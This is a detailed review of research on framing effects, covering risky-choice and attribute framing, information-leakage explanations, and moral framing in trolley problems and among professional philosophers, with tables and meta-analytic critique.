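Under Tombu and Mandel's explicated valence account (2015), an option's appeal depends on whether its description mentions only a good aspect, only a bad aspect, or both. In the standard gain version, the description of the certain option is only good and that of the gamble is mixed, so the certain option is more attractive. In the loss version, the description of the certain option is only bad and that of the gamble is again mixed, so the gamble is more attractive. Claus and Walch point out that earlier rating studies fit this account, because people rated the two descriptions of the certain option differently but not the two descriptions of the gamble.

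If this were the whole explanation, the framing effect would disappear whenever both versions mentioned the same aspects. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested this with every combination of descriptions. Each of the two options can mention its good aspect, its bad aspect or both, which gives nine combinations for the gain wording and nine for the loss wording. Pairing each gain version with each loss version gives 81 pairs, and in nine of them both versions mention the same aspects.

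DeKay and Dou scored a description +1 if it mentioned only the good aspect, −1 if it mentioned only the bad aspect and 0 if it mentioned both. Their model predicts the preference for the gamble from a subtraction:

valence of the gamble − valence of the certain option

The difference is 0 − 1 = −1 in the standard gain version, which favours the certain option, and 0 − (−1) = +1 in the standard loss version, which favours the gamble. When both options are fully described, the difference is 0 under either wording, so the model predicts no framing effect.

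DeKay and Dou recruited 906 people online and 521 students, who each made four choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The valence score predicted their choices well but left a considerable framing effect unexplained. An effect appeared even when both options were complete, which earlier studies had generally not found. However, only 97 people saw complete options, and the certain option always came first.

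DeKay repeated the experiment in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, with 1,697 American adults. The sample resembled the population in gender, race, region and income, but had too few people over 60 or without a college education. DeKay randomized the order of the two options and assigned far more people, 477 in all, to the complete descriptions. The table shows how often people chose the certain option in some of the pairings.

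| What the descriptions include | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problem | 76.2% | 52.5% | 23.7 |
| Both options complete | 75.0% | 65.1% | 9.9 |
| Gamble without its zero outcome | 63.3% | 70.4% | −7.1 |
| Gamble with only its zero outcome | 88.7% | 17.7% | 71.0 |
| Certain option as "400 not saved" or "200 do not die" | 64.8% | 74.5% | −9.7 |

An experimenter can produce anything from a reversed effect to one three times the normal size by choosing what to leave out. The largest reversal, about 41 points, came from a pairing not shown in the table. Its gain version gave only bad news about the certain option and only good news about the gamble, and its loss version did the opposite. The wordings "saved" and "die" therefore don't have a fixed effect. A speaker who can also choose which outcomes to mention has far more influence than the standard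 problem suggests.

### How much of the effect remains

With complete descriptions, the gap was 9.9 points, about 42% of the standard gap in the same experiment. Cohen's d, calculated with the log-odds formula, fell from about 0.59 to about 0.26. DeKay and Dou's poster *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024), which covers all three samples, describes the remaining effect as half the standard one. So a little more than half of the usual framing effect seems to come from mismatched descriptions. The proportion is uncertain because only 118 people in the replication saw the standard problem.

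The remaining effect is well established. DeKay found that the odds of choosing the gamble were 1.84 times as high under the loss wording, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 2.5. The effect was significant in three of the four scenarios, and it was significant regardless of which option came first. Framing effects also occurred with incomplete descriptions, since seven of the nine matched pairs showed a significant effect. For example, 63% chose the certain option when both options mentioned only how many people might be saved, compared with 48% when both mentioned only how many might not die.

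Completing the descriptions mostly changed answers to the loss version. Adding "400 people will not be saved" to "200 people will be saved" lowered the share choosing the certain option from 76% to 75%. Adding "200 people will not die" to "400 people will die" raised it from 52% to 65%. Each of the standard groups contained only about 60 people, so the difference between the two changes could be partly chance. It would still be worth testing whether completing a negative description generally changes choices more than completing a positive one.

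Earlier studies probably found no effect with complete descriptions partly because their samples were small. According to DeKay, they typically had fewer than 100 people in that comparison. An experiment with 50 people per version, each making one choice, would detect a 10-point gap only about one time in five, so several nonsignificant results would be expected even if a gap that size existed. The earlier studies also took place mostly outside the United States and used different scenarios, so DeKay does not rule out a real difference between populations or procedures.

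### Which explanations fit

Prospect theory can accommodate some effect with fully described options if "saved" and "die" still give readers different reference points. But it does not explain why the effect would shrink when the certain option is fully described, or reverse when the gamble's description omits the zero outcome. It also does not specify how readers should value a negative statement such as "400 people will not be saved".

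Fuzzy-trace theory and the valence account both predict most of the changes between descriptions, but they have difficulty explaining the effect that remains when both options are complete. DeKay tested three versions of fuzzy-trace theory, which differ in how they compare "some people will not be saved" with "no people will be saved". None of the three predicts the remaining effect. The possibility that nobody is saved still counts against the gamble, but the statement that some people will not be saved now counts against the certain option, and the two cancel out. The original valence account doesn't predict the effect either.

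The "at least" explanation is hard to separate from the valence account. "At least 200 people will be saved" suggests a better outcome than exactly 200, and "at least 400 people will not be saved" suggests a worse one than exactly 400. In its simplest form, the explanation therefore makes the same predictions as DeKay and Dou's scores for all 18 descriptions. A more flexible version fitted the choices well, but it gave the gamble's wording almost twice as much weight as the certain option's. Mandel had found that people are *less* likely to read "at least" into an incomplete gamble, so the explanation would predict the opposite. Like the others, it predicts no effect with complete options.

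DeKay's own solution starts from the wording of the complete descriptions. The gain version uses "400 people will not be saved" where the loss version uses "400 people will die". The facts are the same, but "not saved" sounds milder than "die". "400 people will not be saved" also sounds less extreme than the gamble's "no people will be saved". Similarly, "200 people will not die" is less positive than "no people will die".

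To allow for this, DeKay rescaled the valence of the certain option with a factor f, which equals 1 if the negative statements are as extreme as the zero outcomes and is smaller if they are milder:

- gain wording: f × valence + (1 − f)
- loss wording: f × valence − (1 − f)

A complete description, which had a valence of 0, now has a valence of 1 − f under the gain wording and −(1 − f) under the loss wording. The certain option therefore remains somewhat more attractive when outcomes are described as people saved. The model predicts a framing effect in any matched pair of 1 − f times the standard effect. DeKay estimated f at 0.61 from the choices, so the predicted effect is 39% of the standard effect, close to the 42% in the raw percentages.

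This was the only version of any theory DeKay tested that left no significant framing effect unexplained. He had not preregistered it, and he estimated f from the same choices he used to test the model, so its good fit there is not surprising. The same value of f also removed the unexplained effect in DeKay and Dou's two earlier samples, which is a better test. Even so, f is inferred from choices. DeKay recommends asking people to rate the descriptions themselves, which could show directly whether "400 people will not be saved" strikes readers as milder than "no people will be saved".

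## Attribute framing of success and failure rates

Attribute framing concerns a single fact about one thing, such as how often a treatment works or fails, rather than a gamble. Someone who reads that beef is 75% lean can work out that it is 25% fat, so the unstated outcomes are less in doubt than in the disease problem.

Ground beef is the standard example. In a 1985 study cited in *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, people thought they were more likely to buy beef described by its percentage of lean than by its percentage of fat. Levin and Gaeth (1988) then tested whether the label still mattered once people had eaten the meat. Consumers read that ground beef was "75% lean" or "25% fat" and rated its taste, greasiness, quality and leanness. Some also tasted the beef, which was the same in every case, either before or after they read the label. Ratings were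 more favourable under the "lean" label, but the gap was smaller among people who had tasted the beef. It made no difference whether the label came before or after the tasting.

Levin and Gaeth explained this with an averaging model. Suppose a person's rating is a weighted average of the impression from the label (L) and the impression from the taste (T):

rating = (w₁L + w₂T) / (w₁ + w₂)

The wording changes only L, so the gap between the two groups is the gap in L multiplied by w₁/(w₁ + w₂). If the label alone produces a gap of 2 points and people give the taste equal weight, the gap falls to 1 point. If they give the taste three times as much weight, it falls to half a point. Kühberger cites more recent research in which the effect shrinks or disappears when people can try the product. Attribute frames should therefore have the largest effect when people have little other information.

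In some cases, though, the wording changes what people experience. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* (2019) reviews studies of side effects that arise because people expect them. In one study, patients with heart or lung disease read either that 60% of people do not get a sore arm from a flu vaccine or that 40% do. Three days later, those who read the positive version reported fewer side effects and had missed less work. In another, healthy volunteers took placebo tablets that they believed were a well-known medicine. The positive wording reduced how many of them attributed side effects to the tablets, but not the number or severity of side effects among those who did.

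### Survival and mortality rates

*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982) is the best-known medical example. The researchers asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many patients out of 100 were alive at each point in time, and others read how many had died.

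| Stage | Surgery: alive / dead | Radiation: alive / dead |
|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| One year | 68 / 32 | 77 / 23 |
| Five years | 34 / 66 | 22 / 78 |

In an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, participants chose between surgery and radiation after reading either survival or mortality rates. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18% chose radiation when they read survival rates and 44% when they read mortality rates, a gap of 26 points, or a d of about 0.70. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports a smaller gap of 17 points for the same experiment, with 75% choosing surgery under the survival wording and 58% under the mortality wording. The two papers probably describe different groups of participants. McNeil and colleagues also varied whether they named the treatments, and the groups that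 Tversky and Kahneman describe contain only about half of the 1,153 participants.

Surgery carries the immediate risk, yet it was more popular under the positive wording, whereas in the disease problem positive wording makes people avoid the risky option. Tversky and Kahneman argue that the difference between 10 deaths and none seems larger than the difference between 90 survivors and 100, so the mortality wording makes surgery's main drawback more striking.

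The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians, or among business students with statistical training, than among clinic patients. *Puzzle*, a short teaching item about the experiment, reports that 84% of the physicians chose surgery under the survival wording and 50% under the mortality wording. It simplifies the experiment by mentioning only the one-month rates and calling all the physicians surgeons, so these percentages are less reliable than the overall ones.

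Macchi and Zulato suspected that many people had misread the mortality figures. For surgery, the 32 deaths after one year include the 10 during treatment, and the 66 after five years include those 32. A reader who takes each number as a new set of deaths will count a total of 108 deaths for surgery and 101 for radiation, so radiation seems better in the long run as well as the short run. Readers are unlikely to make this mistake with the survival figures, because people alive after five years must also have been alive after one.

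They first repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students. Of these, 81% chose surgery under the survival wording and 20% under the mortality wording, a much larger gap than in the original experiment. Students of medicine and statistics also showed the effect. Several participants complained that the deaths added up to more than 100.

In a second experiment, with 180 students, half read the original format and half read a version in which the later figures counted only new deaths ("22 more", "34 more"). With the original format, 64% chose surgery under the survival wording and 22% under the mortality wording. With the new format, the figures were 73% and 71%. Each group had only about 45 people, so the 2-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −16 to 21 points. A gap of 17 points, like the one Macchi and Zulato report for the 1982 experiment, is still possible, but the drop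 from 42 points to 2 is too large to be chance.

A third experiment supports the idea that people misread the numbers. All 430 participants read about deaths. Only 17% chose surgery with the original format, compared with 69% when the figures counted new deaths and 59% when they gave the deaths within each interval. About half of those who read the original format said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% in each of the other groups. Of those who chose radiation after reading the original format, 45% gave the false reason that it worked better in the long term.

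Much of this effect may therefore come from arithmetic mistakes rather than different feelings about "survive" and "die". It is uncertain how much of the 1982 result such mistakes explain, since the original participants read English wording and showed a smaller gap than the Italian students.

Siminoff and Fetting also found little sign of the effect in real decisions. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions*, they studied 100 patients deciding with their physicians on further treatment for breast cancer, and found no significant association between how the physicians framed the outcomes and which treatments the patients chose. But the physicians tended to frame outcomes in similar ways, which left little variation to study, and 100 patients are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

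### Pooled estimates

At least two meta-analyses of attribute framing had appeared before Kühberger wrote in 2023 that he was not aware of one. One, from 2005, covered 51 papers published between 1997 and 2003 and included 30 estimates of attribute framing. The weighted average of these estimates was d = 0.26 (95% CI 0.18 to 0.34), compared with 0.44 for risky-choice framing.

The individual results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average of 0.26 is a poor predictor of what any particular experiment will find. Results ranged from −0.60 to 2.03, and 27% were in the opposite direction from the usual effect. The average was 0.22 in student samples and 0.45 in other samples. The confidence interval is too narrow for results this mixed because it comes from a model that assumes a single true effect.

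The meta-analysis included only two unpublished papers. Its check for publication bias estimated that it would take 413 missing studies with no effect to make the attribute-framing average nonsignificant. This makes it unlikely that selective publication produced the whole effect, but it does not show that the average is accurate. Weighting by precision lowered the average from 0.40 to 0.26, so the smaller studies must have found larger effects on average. Selective publication can produce this pattern, which is one reason to doubt the average.

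Freling, Vincent and Henard (2014), in *When not to accentuate the positive*, analysed 107 published articles to find out when attribute framing works best. They used construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. Framing was most effective when the wording was as abstract or concrete as the reader's psychological distance from the event called for, and a follow-up experiment supported this. If they are right, the advantage of a positive label varies between studies partly because the wording suited some audiences better than others.

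A meta-analysis of food studies by Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues found that positive wording improved people's attitudes towards products, but its effect on their intentions was close to zero and not significant. Their definition of attribute framing also includes contrasts between harm and benefit, which are not always equivalent descriptions. Still, the difference between attitudes and intentions is a reason not to assume that a better rating for "lean" beef means more sales.

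### Medicines and scientific findings

*The effect of attribute framing on beliefs and attitudes* (2025) reports two preregistered framing experiments about allergy medicines, each with 375 American adults. Participants saw a picture of a branded or generic medicine and read about its results in clinical trials. In the positive version, the medicine reduced symptoms for about 74% of people, and in the negative version, it produced no reduction for about 26%. The researchers expected framing to matter more for the generic medicines, which were less familiar.

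In the first experiment, the average rating on a 10-point scale combining attitudes and beliefs about effectiveness was 7.73 after the positive version and 5.51 after the negative one. In the second, which used different medicines, the averages were 7.70 and 6.19. The reported F values imply a d of about 1.4 in the first experiment and 0.9 in the second. In both, the wording mattered much more than the brand, whose effect was about 0.3 in the first and slightly under 0.4 in the second. Contrary to expectation, generic medicines gained no more from positive wording than branded ones did.

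These effects are several times the pooled average. The researchers had based their sample size on an average from an earlier review, equivalent to a d of about 0.34. The effects may be larger partly because participants knew little about the trials beyond the framed percentage and then rated almost exactly what it described. The rating scales also had many items, which reduces random variation and so increases d.

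Misreading may have contributed here too. At the end, participants identified the percentage of people whose symptoms the medicine had reduced. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the percentage the participant had read. The negative groups had read 26%, the share of people *without* relief. If the researchers applied this rule literally, most people in those groups thought the medicine worked for only about a quarter of users. The ratings were also much more spread out after the negative version, as one would expect if some readers had worked out the 74% and others had not.

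Barnes, Tobin and colleagues (2016), in *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, compared the effect of wording with the effect of the replication rate itself. Participants rated unfamiliar scientific claims, some alone and some with the results of replication attempts. One group read the percentage of attempts that had succeeded, and the other read the percentage that had failed. The researchers compared each rating with the average rating for the same claim on its own.

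In the first experiment, with 172 students, information about successes raised support for a claim by an average of 0.26 points on a 6-point scale, and information about failures lowered it by 0.67. The 0.93-point gap is about 0.7 standard deviations of a single rating. Support also rose by about 0.019 points per percentage point of the replication rate, so changing the wording had about the same effect as changing the rate by 50 percentage points.

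Barnes and colleagues also calculated the replication rate at which the information would leave support unchanged. It was 31% when people read how many replications succeeded and 79% when they read how many failed. In a more varied sample of 188 American adults, the rates were 52% and 96%. Neither education nor self-reported knowledge of science made a significant difference. Based on the lines fitted to the adults' answers, reading that 10% of replications failed would leave someone with about the same opinion of a finding as reading that 45% succeeded.

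The gap was smaller in two experiments that gave counts instead of percentages, such as "4 of the 10 studies". But counts did not reduce it in the last experiment, in which 662 students chose between two blood-pressure drugs. They read that one study had found Trocamazor much more effective than its rival, and the final sentence described how often other researchers had replicated that finding. The table shows how many students chose Trocamazor.

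| Replications that succeeded | Success wording | Failure wording |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 62% | 54% |
| 43% | 80% | 43% |
| 81% | 90% | 49% |
| 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 2 of 5 | 81% | 46% |
| 4 of 10 | 82% | 36% |

Under the success wording, more participants chose the drug as the replication rate rose. Under the failure wording, the rate made no significant difference, and roughly half chose the drug whether 8% or 92% of replications had succeeded. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the negative wording may have confused people so much that they chose at random. One of the experiments with counts is consistent with this explanation. When participants read that "0" of 10 replications had failed, their support for the claim fell by an average of 0.62 points, although every replication had succeeded. When they read "none" instead of "0", their support rose by 0.20 points.

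Neither Many Labs project included an attribute-framing problem like these, so their results do not establish how large the effect is. Its direction is consistent across beef, medicines and scientific findings, but its size varies widely. The largest effects tend to come from negative wordings that are hard to understand.

### Associations with the label

According to Kühberger, most researchers explain attribute framing by the associations that a label brings to mind. "Lean" has good associations and "fat" has bad ones, and these affect the judgment. Levin (1987), in *Associative effects of information framing*, found that people had more favourable associations with a purchase of ground beef when they read "percent lean" than when they read "percent fat". He suggested that these associations lead to the difference in ratings. The label changes both associations and ratings, which is consistent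 with his explanation but doesn't prove it, because people might first conclude for some other reason that the beef is good and then have better associations with it.

On this account, attribute framing is a mistake because people have the same information in both cases but let the wording change their judgment. Tversky and Kahneman contrast this with vision, where a white circle still looks round and white when seen from an angle in dim light. Listeners also automatically convert sentences into a standard form, and soon forget whether a speaker used the active or the passive voice. No similar process converts mortality rates into survival rates before people choose a treatment. If people always made that conversion, the two versions of the lung cancer problem would get the same answers.

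### Information leakage

Another explanation is information leakage, in which a listener infers something from a speaker's choice between equivalent wordings. If speakers tend to use two descriptions in different circumstances, the descriptions can give the listener different evidence even though they state the same facts.

In a 2003 study by the psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson, participants described a 4-ounce cup filled to the 2-ounce line. They tended to call it "half full" if it had been empty before and "half empty" if it had been full. The starting point for comparison also affected whether they described the outcome of a medical treatment as the share of patients who survive or the share who die. In further experiments, other participants heard the description and guessed the starting point, and they usually inferred that a "half empty" cup had once been full.

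In 2006, Shlomi Sher and McKenzie found a similar pattern in a task with real cups. Participants had one full cup of water and one empty one, and poured water between them until each was half full, so the cups differed only in how full they had been at the start. When the experimenter asked for the "half empty" cup, participants tended to hand over the one that had started out full. They more often handed over the other when asked for the "half full" cup. Sher and McKenzie argued that description invariance should apply only when a speaker's choice of wording conveys no information relevant to the decision. When it does convey such information, responding differently to each wording need not be irrational.

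A patient often has no idea whether 90% survival is good for a particular operation. Suppose that half of all operations have better survival rates than usual, and that doctors mention survival for 80% of the better ones and 40% of the others, and mention mortality the rest of the time. Bayes' rule gives

odds that the operation is better than usual = prior odds × P(wording | better) / P(wording | not better)

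The prior odds are 1 to 1. When a doctor mentions survival, the odds become 0.8/0.4, or 2 to 1, so the probability rises from 50% to 67%. When a doctor mentions mortality, the odds become 0.2/0.6, or 1 to 3, and the probability falls to 25%. A patient who likes the operation more after hearing about survival is then using the evidence well. Kühberger likewise concludes that framing effects are a sign of well-adapted human judgment, rather than simply of irrationality.

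This defence can also cover experiments in which a researcher assigned the wording at random. The wording then contains no information, but participants don't know that. In the allergy experiments, they read an announcement from the US Food and Drug Administration. If a regulator chose to announce that a medicine fails for 26% of people, readers could reasonably suspect that the result was disappointing.

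Leakage does not justify every response, however. Readers can infer from the wording how a rate compares with what is normal, or what the speaker thinks of it, but the rate itself stays the same. Participants in the study of replication rates knew the exact percentage of successes or could work it out, yet the wording affected their responses as much as a 50-point change in that percentage. It is hard to see how a stranger's choice of words could be that informative. The lower support for claims when "0" of 10 replications had failed is even harder to defend. Experienced physicians should also need a speaker's hints about surgical risk less than patients do, yet the wording of the lung cancer problem affected them just as much.

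The results with tasted beef do not favour either explanation. Tasting gives people something to weigh against the label's associations, but it also gives them direct evidence of quality, so they need not rely on what the label implies. Some framing effects may also occur because people read a percentage as a minimum, as some do with the numbers in the disease problem.

### When the speaker wants to win

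The argument from leakage depends on why speakers choose their words. In the operations example, the word "survival" was informative because doctors used it more often for better operations. A salesman who mentions survival every time provides no such evidence, because he does so for good and bad operations alike, and the odds stay at 1 to 1. A patient who interprets his wording as if a doctor had chosen it will put the chance that the operation is better than usual at 67%, when it is still 50%.

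Listeners are often unsure which kind of speaker they are hearing. If half of the speakers are doctors who behave as described and half are salesmen, a listener will hear the survival rate for 90% of the better operations and 70% of the others. Hearing it then raises the probability that the operation is one of the better ones to only about 56%. It is still reasonable for listeners to respond to the wording, but they should respond much less than if they knew the speaker was a doctor.

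Many political speakers are of the second kind. Ledgerwood (2017) describes opposing campaigns that compete to be the first to frame an event their own way. When one side describes a platform in positive terms, the other can describe the same platform by the number of jobs that would still be lost. A voter who knows which side is speaking could have predicted the wording, and so learns nothing more about the platform from it.

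If framing effects come only from sensible inferences, as the leakage account holds, they should disappear when listeners know that the speaker would have used the same wording whatever the facts were. If they come from associations, this knowledge may not reduce them much, because "lean" still sounds better than "fat" even from a butcher who would always choose it.

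## Moral judgments and the judgments of professional philosophers

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five workmen, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. Philosophers test moral theories against people's intuitions about such cases, so it matters to them whether the intuitions depend on the wording. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, asked participants to resolve several dilemmas in which one set of people or another would die. Half the participants read versions worded in terms of killing, and half read versions worded in terms of saving. The wording strongly influenced the answers, although the outcomes were identical. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reports that in the trolley problem people were more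 likely to agree with pulling the lever when the question described it as saving the five than when it described it as killing the one.

"Saving the five" and "killing the one" name different consequences of pulling the lever, and they describe the same act only because the story mentions both consequences. This makes the trolley wordings a less clean case of equivalence framing than "75% lean" and "25% fat". Their one advantage over the disease problem is that participants knew under either wording that five people would live and one would die, so they had no missing outcomes to fill in.

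In a second study, Petrinovich and O'Neill changed the order of the dilemmas. Order affected the answers in a series that contained only one kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. They concluded that wording and order can both influence moral decisions, but that the effects are not always large and do not always appear. In *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2017) assigned 591 undergraduates to 12 groups. Each group read either the trolley problem or the footbridge version, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it. The wording was positive, neutral or negative, and the number of workers in danger was 5 or 15. Wording again affected the judgments.

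### A meta-analysis of moral framing

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled the published experiments that compare positive and negative wordings of a moral scenario. Of 3,613 articles, they kept 109, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In between-subjects experiments the average effect was d = 0.50 (95% CI 0.44 to 0.57), equivalent to roughly 61% under one wording against 39% under the other. The table shows how the average varied between types of experiment.

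| Comparison | First group | Second group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem / all other scenarios | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.018 |
| Original disease problem / modified versions of it | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Human lives at risk / no lives at risk | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Students / other participants | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| In person / online | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Only the difference between the original disease problem and all other scenarios was significant. These data do not show that students were more susceptible to framing than other people, and online experiments gave the same result as laboratory ones.

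Most of the data in the meta-analysis come from one problem, although its title suggests a wide range of moral judgments. Of 243 effect sizes, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from versions with different numbers or a different catastrophe, and about 36 from other kinds of scenario. If each effect size counts equally, those 36 must average about 0.28 for the whole "other scenarios" group to average 0.46. This calculation is rough because the real weights were not equal, but it suggests that moral framing effects outside the disease problem are about half as large as the headline figure.

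It is also debatable whether the disease problem calls for a moral judgment. Participants say which programme they favour, and McDonald and colleagues had a rule excluding studies that measure choices or preferences instead of moral judgments. Demaree-Cotton applied a similar rule in her review and left out both the disease problem and the experiments by Petrinovich and O'Neill. The case for including the disease problem is that choosing between two programmes when other people's lives are at stake means deciding what ought to be done.

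The results varied much more than chance would explain. McDonald and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments, and that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the true effects are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between about −0.1 and 1.1. The average of 0.50 is therefore a poor predictor of the effect in a new moral scenario.

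### Why 0.67 is not a larger effect than 0.50

Nineteen of the articles used within-subjects designs, with an average effect of d = 0.67 (95% CI 0.45 to 0.89). McDonald and colleagues warn against comparing this average with the between-subjects average, because the two kinds of d have different denominators. The higher within-subjects average therefore doesn't show that framing has more influence on people who see both versions.

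In a between-subjects study, the denominator is the standard deviation of people's answers. In a within-subjects study, the researcher first subtracts each person's answer under one wording from their answer under the other. The average of these differences is then divided by *their* standard deviation, which depends on how consistent people are. If r is the correlation between a person's two answers, and answers are equally spread out under both wordings, then

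within-subjects d = between-subjects d / √(2(1 − r))

The two measures agree when r is 0.5. An effect of 0.50 becomes 0.67 when r is 0.72 and 0.40 when r is 0.2, although the wording moves the average answer by the same amount in each case. The higher figure could therefore simply mean that people's two answers were fairly similar.

### The gap between the corrected average and the replications

McDonald and colleagues found clear signs of publication bias. Small studies reported larger effects than large ones, and many results lay just past the threshold for significance. They suspected selective publication or p-hacking. They corrected for this with trim-and-fill, which added 93 imputed studies and lowered the average effect size from 0.50 to 0.22 (95% CI 0.16 to 0.28), roughly the difference between 55% and 45%.

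This is hard to reconcile with the Many Labs estimate for the disease problem, a d of 0.60 that is free of publication bias. Correcting a literature for publication bias should bring its average effect closer to the result of an unbiased replication. Here the uncorrected average was already slightly below the Many Labs estimate, and the correction moved it much further away.

The two figures differ partly because Many Labs used only the disease problem, which produces a larger effect than the other scenarios do. But the meta-analysis contains too few other scenarios for this to explain much of the difference. Even if the disease problem and its modified versions all had a true effect of 0.60, and the remaining 36 effect sizes came from scenarios where wording makes no difference, the average would still be 0.51.

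Most of the gap probably comes from trim-and-fill. When results vary this much, a standard meta-analysis gives large and small studies fairly similar weights, so equal weights are a reasonable approximation. For 93 extra studies to pull the average of 243 results from 0.50 down to 0.22, they would need an average effect of about −0.5. The correction therefore implies dozens of unpublished experiments in which people strongly preferred the *gamble* when they read about lives saved. None of the 36 samples in Many Labs showed a significant effect in that direction. If the 93 missing experiments had found no effect, the average would have fallen only to 0.36.

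Trim-and-fill produces such studies because it adds a mirror image of each unmatched study, however implausible the result. But journals that reject nonsignificant findings mostly suppress results near zero, and an experiment that significantly reversed a famous effect would be publishable. The asymmetry may also arise without any suppression. A researcher who uses the standard disease problem can expect a large effect and make do with a small sample, whereas one who tests a subtler variation needs a large sample. Small studies would then show larger effects.

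The figure of 0.22 should therefore not replace the replicated effect for the disease problem. Published studies of that problem average 0.55, which is, if anything, slightly lower than what Many Labs found, so publication bias does not seem to have inflated the average much. There is no such check for the other moral scenarios. Their average is already lower, and the signs of bias in the literature are a good reason to think the true figure is lower still.

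### Do 80% of moral intuitions survive a change of frame?

The size of these effects matters to a dispute in moral philosophy. Moral intuitionists hold that some moral judgments are justified without support from other beliefs. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects that framing effects make such judgments unreliable. If someone would call an act right under one description and wrong under an equivalent one, at least one answer is mistaken, and if such mistakes are common, moral judgments need independent confirmation.

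Demaree-Cotton accepts that unreliable intuitions need confirmation, but argues that Sinnott-Armstrong never showed how often framing changes them. She estimates this by comparing the percentages of people who make the same judgment under each frame. If 90% call an act right under one frame and 20% do under the other, she infers that the frame determines the judgment of 70% and that the other 30% would have answered the same way under either frame. She applied this method to the published experiments and found that on average about 80% of people would have kept their judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if its probability of error is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% reliability is probably good enough for an initial justification that later evidence could overturn.

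McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, point out that the subtraction does not establish her figure. As with the disease problem, the difference between two groups is only the minimum share of people whose answer depends on the frame. In one experiment in her review, by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, participants judged a man who lies to sell a defective car, with either a friend or a stranger as the buyer. When the stranger version came first, 88% judged it worse to deceive the friend, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. Demaree-Cotton concludes that 78% would have answered the same way in either order, but these percentages are consistent with anything from 54% to 78%. For another pair of results in her review, 70% and 54%, the range is 24% to 84%. Her average of 80% is therefore an upper limit, correct only if nobody moves against the general trend.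 She states that assumption explicitly, and it may be roughly true, but the experiments do not test it.

Another of her simplifications works against her own conclusion. She treats the share of judgments that depend on the frame as the error rate. Someone whose answer depends on the frame is wrong under only one of the two frames, so if both are equally common and 20% of people are susceptible, framing makes only 10% of the answers wrong. People whose answers stay the same can still be wrong for other reasons.

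The 80% figure also has little to do with equivalence framing. McDonald and colleagues describe Demaree-Cotton's review as mainly about positive and negative wordings, but it contains no comparison of "save" with "kill". Her average comes from 30 significant results. In 26, the researchers changed the order or context of the scenarios, and in the other four they changed the person who acts from a stranger to "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this last change is morally irrelevant, since people know more about their own motives and abilities than about a stranger's.

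Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors had made a similar case against the philosopher Joshua May, who argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), they criticize his estimates and argue that framing would be a problem for moral beliefs even if the estimates were right. How much unreliability is acceptable depends partly on the stakes, since an error rate that is harmless in a thought experiment may be unacceptable in a judgment that could break up a family.

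Even a correct average would not show how the effect is distributed across people. Everyone might have a 20% chance of being swayed on each occasion, or a fifth of people might be swayed every time. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges both possibilities and suspects that the actual distribution is somewhere in between. To find out, researchers have to question the same people more than once. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of moral framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

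Studies that give the same people two wordings of a dilemma need a baseline, because people also change their answers when the wording stays the same. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), Paul Rehren asked people to judge the same six dilemmas three times, about a week apart. Some changed their judgments, and he found that reconsidering their reasons could not easily explain the changes. Counting every changed answer as a framing effect therefore includes some changes that would have happened anyway.

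### Professional philosophers

One reply to Sinnott-Armstrong is that philosophers' intuitions might be more reliable than those of untrained participants, because philosophers spend years learning to separate relevant from irrelevant features of a case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other fields.

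After two trolley problems, each participant answered two problems modelled on the disease problem. One involved a disease expected to kill 800 people, with a choice between saving 200 and a 1/4 chance of saving all 800. The other involved a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600, with the original probabilities. Every participant saw one problem in the "saved" wording and the other in the "die" wording, in random order. The answers to whichever came first give an ordinary between-subjects comparison:

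| Group | Chose the gamble under "die" | Chose the gamble under "saved" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 |

These gaps correspond to a d of about 1.1 for the philosophers and 1.0 for the others. Both effects are much larger than in Many Labs and close to the original 1981 result, though it is unclear why. Education evidently did not reduce the effect. By Demaree-Cotton's subtraction method, at most 53% of the philosophers would have given the same answer under either wording, which is below the 55% that Sinnott-Armstrong considered clearly too low.

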